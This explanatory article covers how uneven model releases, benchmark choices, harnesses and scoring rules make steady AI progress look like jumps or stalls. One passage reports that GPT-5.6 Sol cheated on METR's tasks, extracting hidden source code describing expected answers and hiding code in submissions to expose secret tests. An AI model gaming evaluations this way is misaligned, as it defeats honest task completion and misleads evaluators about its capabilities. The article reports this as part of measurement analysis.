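# Apparent jumps in AI progress: how sparse model releases make a steady trend look like a staircase, and how to recognise a real break

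## How a steady trend turns into steps

An apparent jump in AI progress is a sudden rise in the measured ability of AI systems, whether or not the technology has started improving faster. Such jumps are common because the companies that build the leading systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, work on them all year, but the public can test the results only when a company releases a new model. Researchers then run the model on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) and compare its scores with those of older models. Between releases there is nothing new to test, so the highest known score stays the same. At the next release it rises by whatever the developers gained in the meantime.

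The *underlying trend* is the path of capability over time, most of which outsiders never observe directly. A *release gap* is the time between two models that an observer counts, so it depends on which models they choose. Somebody who compares OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 with its GPT-5 of August 2025 has a gap of 29 months, although OpenAI released many models in between. A *step* is the rise in the best score at one release, or between the two models under comparison.

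### Pace times gap

For example, an underlying trend might climb steadily at 14 points a year. This is a realistic rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best score on its main index has risen in a straight line at that rate since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. Models without this feature improved at 6 points a year.

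Suppose that developers release a new model every month and that each one sits exactly on the trend. The best score then rises by about 1.2 points at a time, which few people would notice. If they release every six months instead, each model brings 7 points. With one release a year the step is 14 points, and it probably makes the news. The developers have worked at the same speed in all of these cases. The rule is simply

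step = pace × release gap.

Real releases are unevenly spaced. In Epoch AI's table, the thirteen models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026 came 16 to 104 days apart. An exaggerated example with gaps of 3, 12 and 2 months shows how the same trend looks when releases are uneven.

| Release | Month | Gap before it (months) | Score | Step | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
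| A | 0 | – | 140.0 | – | – |
| B | 3 | 3 | 143.5 | 3.5 | 1.17 |
| C | 15 | 12 | 157.5 | 14.0 | 1.17 |
| D | 17 | 2 | 159.8 | 2.3 | 1.17 |

The models gain the same number of points per month throughout, but they are released at uneven intervals. Model C looks like a breakthrough because its step is four times as large as the one before. Model D, released two months later, adds only a sixth as much as C did, so the field seems to have run out of ideas. The leap and the slowdown are both *sampling artifacts*, which are steps or flat stretches caused by when people observed the models rather than by a change in the pace of progress.

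### Why the record is always a staircase

Most charts of AI progress show a *record line*, which gives the best score of any model released by each date. The line never falls, because a weaker new model does not lower the record, and it rises only when someone releases a better model. It is therefore a staircase whether the underlying progress is smooth or comes in bursts. Only the size of the steps, compared with the time since the previous step, can be evidence of bursts.

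The flat parts mislead people at least as much as the steps. In this idealised case, the record matches the trend on release day, then falls behind by 1.2 points a month until the next release. In the example above, the record at month 14 is still model B's 143.5, although the trend has gained almost 13 points since B came out. An observer who looks back over the previous six months, or even ten, finds no change and could easily argue from accurate data that AI progress has stalled. Someone writing on a random day is also more likely to be in a long gap than a short one. In the example, the chance of being in the twelve-month gap is 12 in 17, or about 70%.

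The record line also runs flat at the right-hand edge of the chart, from the latest record to today, because nobody has yet released a model that beats that record. Every up-to-date record line therefore appears to end in a small stall.

A change in how often companies release models can also look like a change in the pace of progress. The record line sits on average 7 points below the trend with yearly releases (half of a 14-point step), but only about half a point below it with monthly releases. If companies moved from yearly to monthly releases, the record line would gain about six points on the trend without the trend speeding up. To deal with this problem, one version of the analysis in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) joins successive records with straight lines, while another keeps each record flat until the next one. The main conclusions held in both versions.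 The straight line is closer to what probably happened between two releases, but nobody can draw it until the later release arrives, so it can't show whether progress has stalled this month.

### Two measures of capability

The figure of 14 points comes from the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Epoch AI estimates that an individual benchmark is useful for one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right. The ECI therefore combines many benchmarks, 41 by Epoch AI's count, using a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The calculation estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model at the same time, so a model gets more credit for doing well where others do badly. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024,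 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a gain of 10 points should mean the same anywhere on the scale. Anthropic's own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), includes the company's internal benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a different unit. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve for the chance of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure describes how hard the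 tasks are, not how long GPT-5 can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's horizon grows by multiplication, so analysts plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Suppose it starts at one hour and doubles every four months. After sixteen months it has gone from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. On an ordinary scale the last step is eight times as tall as the first, so growth seems to speed up sharply at the end of the chart, though the rate of doubling never changed. On a logarithmic scale every doubling has the same height and the series is a straight line. The rule of pace times gap still works if pace is measured in doublings. At three doublings a year, a six-month gap brings one and a half doublings, which multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. The choice of scale rests on evidence from METR,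 which compared several curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. Steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line on the ordinary scale or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

### What can lie behind a step

A visible step can come from sampling, from measurement or from a real change in progress, and one step may contain some of each.

The sampling gaps depend on evaluators as well as on the companies that release models. METR cautions that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. Anyone who follows progress only through METR's chart therefore sees longer gaps, and so larger steps, than the release calendar would give.

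Measurement produces steps when the yardstick stretches or shifts. The simplest case is a single benchmark. Under the ECI's formula the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, meaning how sharply the benchmark separates models close to its own level. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. When a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year that takes less than nine months. A company that put only the ARC-AGI result in its announcement could present nine ordinary months as a near tripling, with no false number anywhere.

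A modest step between two models may also reflect only uncertainty in the estimates. In a January post on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The suite has only about 230 tasks spanning one second to more than twenty hours, so an estimate depends heavily on which tasks happen to be common at a given length. In March METR (2026) added that reasonable alternative ways of fitting the curve would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure works worst for the newest models.

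The ECI is steadier, but a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it, because Epoch AI recalculates all scores together as new results come in. In one of its earlier tables, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is about two points below Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, but in the later table with the 14-point trend, it is a quarter of a point above. Two points equal about seven weeks of progress at the usual pace. Whether GPT-5.2 raised the record in December 2025 or only came close therefore depends on the table.

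The remaining case is a *trend break*, a change in progress itself that would still appear with perfect measurement and daily releases. It can be a *level jump*, a one-off gain above the trend after which progress continues at the old pace, or a *slope change*, a lasting change in the pace. The two can look the same for a long time, but their consequences are very different. A level jump of 5 points above the 14-point trend leaves the index 5 points higher than it would otherwise be, both one year later and three years later. Raising the pace from 14 to 19 points a year also leaves it 5 points higher after one year, but 15 points higher after three.

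A one-off jump and a steeper trend can occur together, and the best-documented example is the arrival of reasoning models. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found both on three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's horizon, with the new trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. It found no acceleration on the fourth measure, based on WeirdML results, but it had only about a year of earlier data there and so had little power to detect a break. The three measures that sped up lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models directly for the tasks, so the break may be narrower than it appears from the headline numbers.

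Even without a break in the trend, some models are a little strong for their release date and others a little weak. The *residual scatter* is how far models usually fall above or below the fitted trend. When a strong model follows a weak one, the step between them is large even though the trend has not changed. The useful quantity is therefore the *surplus*, the part of a step that the previous pace and the elapsed time do not explain, measured in points or in months of progress. The surplus means little until we know how large the residual scatter is.

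### What a misreading costs a forecaster

Mistaking a sampling artifact for a slope change produces a forecast error that grows with time. Suppose a forecaster sees model C's 14-point step in the table above and concludes that the pace has doubled to 28 points a year. The forecast for one year later will be 14 points too high. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. If that still holds, the error is nearly three doublings, which means the forecast predicts tasks about seven times as long as those AI will actually manage. Mistaking a real acceleration for an accident of release dates makes the forecast too low, and that error also grows every year.

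That second mistake matters because some researchers expect progress to speed up sharply once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, proposes using its method to detect such an acceleration, among other uses. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the ECI, up from the previous record of 169 and higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. They noted that AI's growing part in AI research could accelerate progress, and added that the score was "just one data point".

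## Filling in the releases between two version numbers

To examine a large step between two models, a reader can start by listing the models that all developers released in between, with their dates and their scores on a single measure. Epoch AI's table has well over a hundred models from the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The list matters most for models with neighbouring version numbers like these, because readers can easily assume that one directly followed the other. The gap between GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, and GPT-4 was longer, at about 34 months.

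### GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale

Few benchmarks can usefully compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. By the time GPT-5 came out, other models were close to the maximum score on most tests where GPT-3 had done respectably. OpenAI's o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval, a programming test. Epoch AI therefore uses METR's time horizon, and finds a 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

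On those figures the second step is about a third smaller, but it also took less time. A 36-fold gain over 34 months is 5.2 doublings, or one every 6.6 months. A 25-fold gain over 29 months is 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. The pace was nearly the same in both gaps, and if anything slightly faster in the second.

These horizons come from METR's original suite of 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR replaced it with a suite of 228, and the results changed considerably. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

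| Model | Release | Horizon, original suite | Horizon, 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | not tested |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | | 25-fold | 61-fold |
| Months per doubling | | 6.2 | 4.9 |

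The two oldest values are from dmccreary's *AI Doubling Rate*, a page that reproduces METR's early data. METR re-ran only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. It left out GPT-3, which would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. For its own long-run trend, METR joins the old values of the earliest models to the new values of the later ones. Doing the same here gives a 24-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or a doubling every 7.5 months, so progress would appear about 50% faster after GPT-4 than before it. Some of that difference may come from joining the two sets of values, because the new tasks cut GPT-4's horizon by 35% and their effect on GPT-3's is unknown.

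The 61-fold gain is probably too high as well. Until March 2026, METR's curve-fitting included a penalty that made every model's success curve slightly too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Both errors inflate the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If GPT-5's fell by the full 20%, the gain would be 49-fold and the doubling time 5.2 months.

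The choice of tasks is a larger source of error. METR's confidence intervals on the 2026 suite run from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. Comparing opposite ends of those intervals gives a gain of anywhere from 17-fold to 300-fold, although the two estimates are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions. The central estimates on both suites show no slowdown after GPT-4, but they don't establish whether progress accelerated.

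### From GPT-4 to GPT-5 in ten steps

The ECI doesn't go back to GPT-3, but it covers the years after GPT-4 much more densely. These are the models that set a record between GPT-4 and GPT-5, with their Epoch AI scores as of September 2026.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
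| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
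| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |

The two versions' scores are 23.8 points apart, but the largest single step between them is 6.6 points. Eight of the ten steps are 2.5 points or less. The early steps are too small to trust, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130, which covers every record score up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Two of the steps, however, are larger than the rest. They belong to o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, and together they account for more than half of the whole rise in less than six months. They may be a real break in the trend. So if there was a jump between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it came in late 2024, before GPT-5 was released.

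The result also depends on which companies' models are on the list. With OpenAI's models alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops out, so the step to o1-mini starts from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and grows to 7.6 points. The name GPT-4 is also ambiguous. OpenAI's June 2023 update scored 121.9, and starting from that version gives a gap of 28 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The safest practice is to note each model's exact version and date and take all scores from one edition of the table.

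Companies choose their version numbers, and OpenAI's haven't tracked capability closely. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, has an ECI of 137.6, five points below o1, which came out two months earlier. The forecaster Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, argues that o1 was the closest thing to a change on the scale of GPT-3 or GPT-4 and should have been called GPT-5. Under that naming, the same models would have produced a step of 16.5 points over 21 months from GPT-4 to "GPT-5", and the August 2025 model would have added another 7.3 points under some other name.

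### Why GPT-5 looked like a slowdown

Many commentators took GPT-5 as a sign that progress was fading. *New Scientist* reported that its modest gains suggested a slowdown, the *New Yorker* asked whether AI might not get much better than this, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a newsletter article that collects these verdicts, argues that critics reached them by comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few weeks or months old, while remembering GPT-4 as an advance on technology from before the chatbot boom.

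On METR's original suite, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes, compared with 114 for Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, and 109 for xAI's Grok 4, then four weeks old. People who called the gain small were right about the comparison with these nearest rivals, which GPT-5 beat by a fifth or a quarter, but its time horizon was 25 times that of GPT-4.

*New Scientist* compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, and its writer gave Obsolete two benchmarks as evidence. On MMLU, the score rose from 44% for GPT-3 to 86% for GPT-4, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. But GPT-4's 42-point gain on MMLU left only 14 points to gain, so no later model could have matched it. On tests with more room to improve, the gains were very large. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming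 problems, and GPT-5 solved 65%.

This reply has a weakness, because anyone who picks tests on which the old model did badly is bound to find large gains. Epoch AI made such a comparison at the time, using prominent benchmarks from each period that the earlier model struggled with. It found dramatic improvements in both gaps, but warned that the choice of tests was subjective and that raw percentage points are an imperfect measure. For some tests it had no results for the original GPT-4, so it used later versions, which would understate the gain. Individual benchmarks can be chosen to support either conclusion, so the time horizon and the ECI are better evidence here.

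Wildeford extrapolated past trends to forecast a METR horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, and he concluded that GPT-5 was on trend. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because his 90% interval ran from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. Even if there had been no progress since April, GPT-5 would have fallen inside that interval, since o3's horizon was already 94 minutes.

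The predicted slowdown did not happen, and the stronger evidence for this came later. GPT-5 scored 150.0, and the line that Epoch AI later fitted to the record-setting reasoning models passes through 150.1 on GPT-5's release date. That fit includes GPT-5, so some agreement is expected, but the record also kept rising at the usual rate. By June 2026 it stood at 162.5, a gain of 12.5 points in ten months.

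Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, another newsletter article, had attributed the sense that progress was slowing to frequent releases, which make each step smaller. It also argued that GPT-5 made an explosive take-off in ability harder to argue for. Wildeford took the release as evidence against the idea, popular after OpenAI first demonstrated o3 in December 2024, that reasoning models would improve extraordinarily fast. A result that follows the existing trend counts against forecasts of a sudden acceleration as much as against forecasts of a stall.

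OpenAI also made the disappointment worse. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised expectations very high, the launch presentation contained mislabelled charts, and the company withdrew its older models without warning, then reversed the decision. It had also put much of its effort into price and convenience. Obsolete calculates that processing a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. Capability charts don't show that drop in price.

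The gap between releases also depended on which models a person had been using. Interconnects expected the people discussing the launch online to be disappointed and nearly everyone else who used ChatGPT to be pleased. Enthusiasts had been using o3 for months. Wildeford estimated that about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, and he thought they were getting a better basic model and fewer errors.

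The misreading reached Washington two days after the launch, when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete links this mood to the administration's decision soon afterwards to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, but its evidence is mostly the order of events.

### A new leader every seven weeks

The leading AI model has changed much more often since 2024. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The second-longest lead was o1's, at 98 days by the release dates in that analysis.

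The gain from seven weeks of progress at the usual pace is often smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so each new leader's improvement over the previous one is usually hard to tell from noise. This is a large part of why steady progress can feel like a series of disappointments.

Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score, however small, as a change of leader, and says that some leads would be moderately longer if it required a statistically significant difference. The edition of the table also matters, as with GPT-5.2. In the edition used for this count, GPT-5.5 Pro is narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5, but in the September edition Claude Fable 5 is ahead by 0.8 points.

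The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 was an outlier that took rivals a long time to match, and that competition has since become much fiercer. Both readings have some merit. GPT-4 is about 3 points above Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models, and Claude 3 Opus is nearly 3 points below it. The year in which the record barely moved therefore starts with a model above the trend and ends with one below it, so progress may have continued in between. The scores from that period are so uncertain, though, that neither model is clearly off the line.

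### ChatGPT and the models before it

To most people, ChatGPT seemed like a sudden advance when it launched in November 2022, but developers had been able to use its predecessors for some time. Obsolete traces ChatGPT's development from GPT-3 in May 2020, through InstructGPT in January 2022, which was trained to follow instructions, to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tuned for conversation and put into ChatGPT. Going by the release date in METR's early data, GPT-3.5 was more than eight months old when ChatGPT launched.

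Someone whose first language model was GPT-3.5 had no earlier model to compare it with, so they saw all the progress up to that point as one step. METR's figures suggest that the pace had been modest, with the time horizon going from about 9 seconds for GPT-3 to about 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, or two doublings in nearly 22 months.

The delay also made progress up to GPT-4 look faster than it was. GPT-4 came out only three and a half months after ChatGPT, with a horizon about nine times as long as that of GPT-3.5. The horizon therefore seemed to double roughly once a month, but the gain had taken a year from GPT-3.5's own release, which gives a doubling time of 3.8 months. This is still fast compared with the average of 6.6 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so GPT-4 remains a large step, though a less surprising one, after GPT-3.5 is filled in. Three models are too few to tell how much of that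 step is scatter. Prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly about the dangers of advanced AI soon after GPT-4, when the apparent pace was at its highest.

The reaction to ChatGPT was partly justified. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, and Obsolete argues that training models to do so made them useful to the general public. METR's technical tasks measure that kind of change poorly. But the change came with the instruction-trained models, the earliest of which date from 2021, and ChatGPT made it visible to the wider public.

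### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A week later its app had risen to the top of Apple's App Store and, according to the Texas broadcaster NBC DFW, unsettled US markets. Obsolete puts the fall in technology shares at a trillion dollars.

DeepSeek had already released V2 in May 2024, with an ECI of 124.6, and V3 on 26 December, with 133.1. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, scored 139.7. R1 came only 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher, but o1-mini had raised the record by almost exactly as much four months earlier, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. R1 was 3 points below OpenAI's o1, which was five weeks older, and V2 had also been 3 points below the best model of its day. Between V2 and R1, DeepSeek and the leading American companies each gained about 15 points.

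DeepSeek was considerably fewer months behind the frontier with R1 than with V2. When V2 was released, it did not match the original GPT-4, which was almost 14 months old. R1 passed o1-mini, which was four months old, but did not reach o1. Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. R1 was therefore unusually close to the frontier, although it did not advance it.

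Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, granted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (29 January 2025) that DeepSeek had in some respects come close to the best American models at lower cost. But he called V3 "not a unique breakthrough" and said it was about what one would expect from the existing trend in costs. According to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he judged DeepSeek's model to be close to American ones that were "7-10 months older".

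Amodei was arguing for export controls against a competitor's country, so his estimate is worth checking. V3 scores higher on the ECI than his estimate implies. Its central score is slightly above that of a Gemini 1.5 Pro version that Google DeepMind had released three months earlier. But its uncertainty range extends down to the score of GPT-4o, which was seven months old, so the low end of Amodei's range is possible. His claim that DeepSeek's progress was no break in the trend is better supported than his estimate of how far behind it was.

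## Checking how the scores at launch were reported

The first scores for a new model usually come from the company that built it. The company chooses the older model for comparison, the benchmarks and the test settings, and each choice can make the improvement look larger or smaller. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with an announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that compares the model with five others on more than thirty tests. Its footnotes disclose most of the choices that matter.

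### The model chosen for comparison

Most of the gains OpenAI describes in the text are over GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. The tables also include models from Anthropic and Google, and Astra's lead over the best of those is much smaller.

| Benchmark | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best rival listed | Gain over Sol (points) | Gain over best rival (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6% | 22.4% | 52.6% | 42.2 | 12.0 |
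| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% | 20.6 | 2.1 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| FrontierCode Main | 53.3% | 47.5% | 53.5% | 5.8 | −0.2 |

The best rival is Claude Fable 5.1 in the first four rows and Claude Fable 5 in the last. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, the gain is nine-tenths smaller when measured against Fable 5.1 instead of Sol.

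Both baselines are valid. A customer who already pays for Sol wants to know how much better Astra is. But someone asking whether the frontier moved needs the best earlier score from any company, because a developer that had fallen behind on a test can improve its score a lot just by catching up.

### The benchmarks in the table

OpenAI opens the announcement with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) and 100% on ExploitBench (attacks on known software flaws). By the company's own figures, these are gains of 15, 92 and 22 points over Sol. They are not typical of the 33 rows in the tables that have a score for both models, excluding tests of safe behaviour. The median gain in those rows is 6.9 points, and eleven gains are below 3 points.

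Missing scores matter too. OpenAI calls Astra the world's best computer-use model, but Fable 5.1 has no score in any of the three computer-use rows. Such gaps can have good reasons. OpenAI says Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on modified versions of the tasks in one of those rows. OpenAI also says it left the Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refuse most of the questions. It did include some unfavourable results, such as Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

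Combining many tests into an index reduces the problem, but somebody still has to choose the tests. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of an index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, 0.3 points above Sol and 4.5 below Fable 5.1. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results on a newer version of the index, where Astra gained 6 points on Sol and tied with Fable 5.1. A reader could have used the older version to argue that OpenAI had stalled, or the newer one to argue that it had caught up. The choice of benchmarks affects Anthropic's AECI in the same way.

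Results on individual tests show how this can happen. Artificial Analysis found that Astra beat Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but did worse on a set of tasks from 44 occupations, where Astra took about half as many turns per task as Sol. On the programming test DeepSWE, Artificial Analysis put Astra 4 points behind Sol, while OpenAI had put it 1.4 points ahead. Small differences like these can depend on the software around the model.

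### Settings and tools

The software around a model, called a *harness*, gives the model its task, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness affected scores more than most new models do.

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 from games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people, not just on how many games it solves. OpenAI's table gives Astra 99.9%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% and Sol 7.8%, with only a footnote to show that Astra ran in a different harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness that produced the other two results. The like-for-like gain is 54.9 points over Sol and 32.5 over Opus 5. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely the comparison of 99.9%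 with 7.8% spread, including to TNW's own launch coverage.

OpenAI had a serious argument for its harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, the company explained that the standard harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old messages, as it does in the company's products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

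ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. It now publishes results for both harnesses. Either harness is reasonable if both models use it, but Sol has no published score with the second harness on the semi-private games where Astra scored 99.9%. If Sol's score there also tripled, it would be around 22%, and Astra's gain over Sol would be about 77 points. ARC Prize still calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change", and a gain of more than 30 points over the best previous standard score supports that description on this benchmark.

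Scores also depend on reasoning effort. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the memory features on, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI's tables report the best score across effort levels, so a user who runs the model at lower effort may see a smaller jump than the announced one.

Limits on time or turns can also put the older model at a disadvantage. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, OpenAI reports 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, a sevenfold gain. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the low score to the benchmark's 300-turn limit and reports that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits, which reduces the gain to about 3.4-fold.

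Tools can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* compared repeated attempts by several systems, and ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system solved. It was also the only one with web search, which Epoch AI considers the likely reason.

### What counts as a success

Evaluators must also decide how to score a model that gets the right result by cheating. METR faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate of detected cheating METR had seen in any public model on its usual harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR (2026) published three versions of Sol's time horizon.

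| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At three doublings a year, the grading rule alone accounts for a difference equal to a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, so progress seems to stall under one rule and jump under another. The estimates are so unstable partly because only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

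METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, basing this partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That may well be right, but the judgement can't be used as evidence that the trend continued, because it relies partly on the trend.

Partial credit causes a different confusion on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long tasks that an AI agent carries out on a desktop computer. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and its collaborators reported that the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Three months later OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra. The two figures use different scores. If sᵢ is the credit for task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks, the definitions in *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, come to this:

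partial score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

binary score = (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Binary scoring gives no credit for a task that is 95% right. Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% with binary scoring and 54.8% with partial credit, so the scoring rule accounts for 34 of the 52 percentage points between the two published figures. Alibaba's Qwen-CUA-Max shows nearly the same gap, with 21.2% and 53.3% in *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

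The remaining 18 points reflect two changes, because OpenAI used a different model and a later edition of the benchmark, restricted to the 82 tasks that work without internet access. On that set, OpenAI's table gives Sol 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 70.2%. Astra leads the best earlier model listed by 2.4 points, equivalent to two tasks. The table has no binary score for Astra, so it doesn't show how often Astra completes a whole task.

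### When the test itself changes

FrontierMath shows how a correction to a benchmark can look like progress. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42% of all problems. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43.

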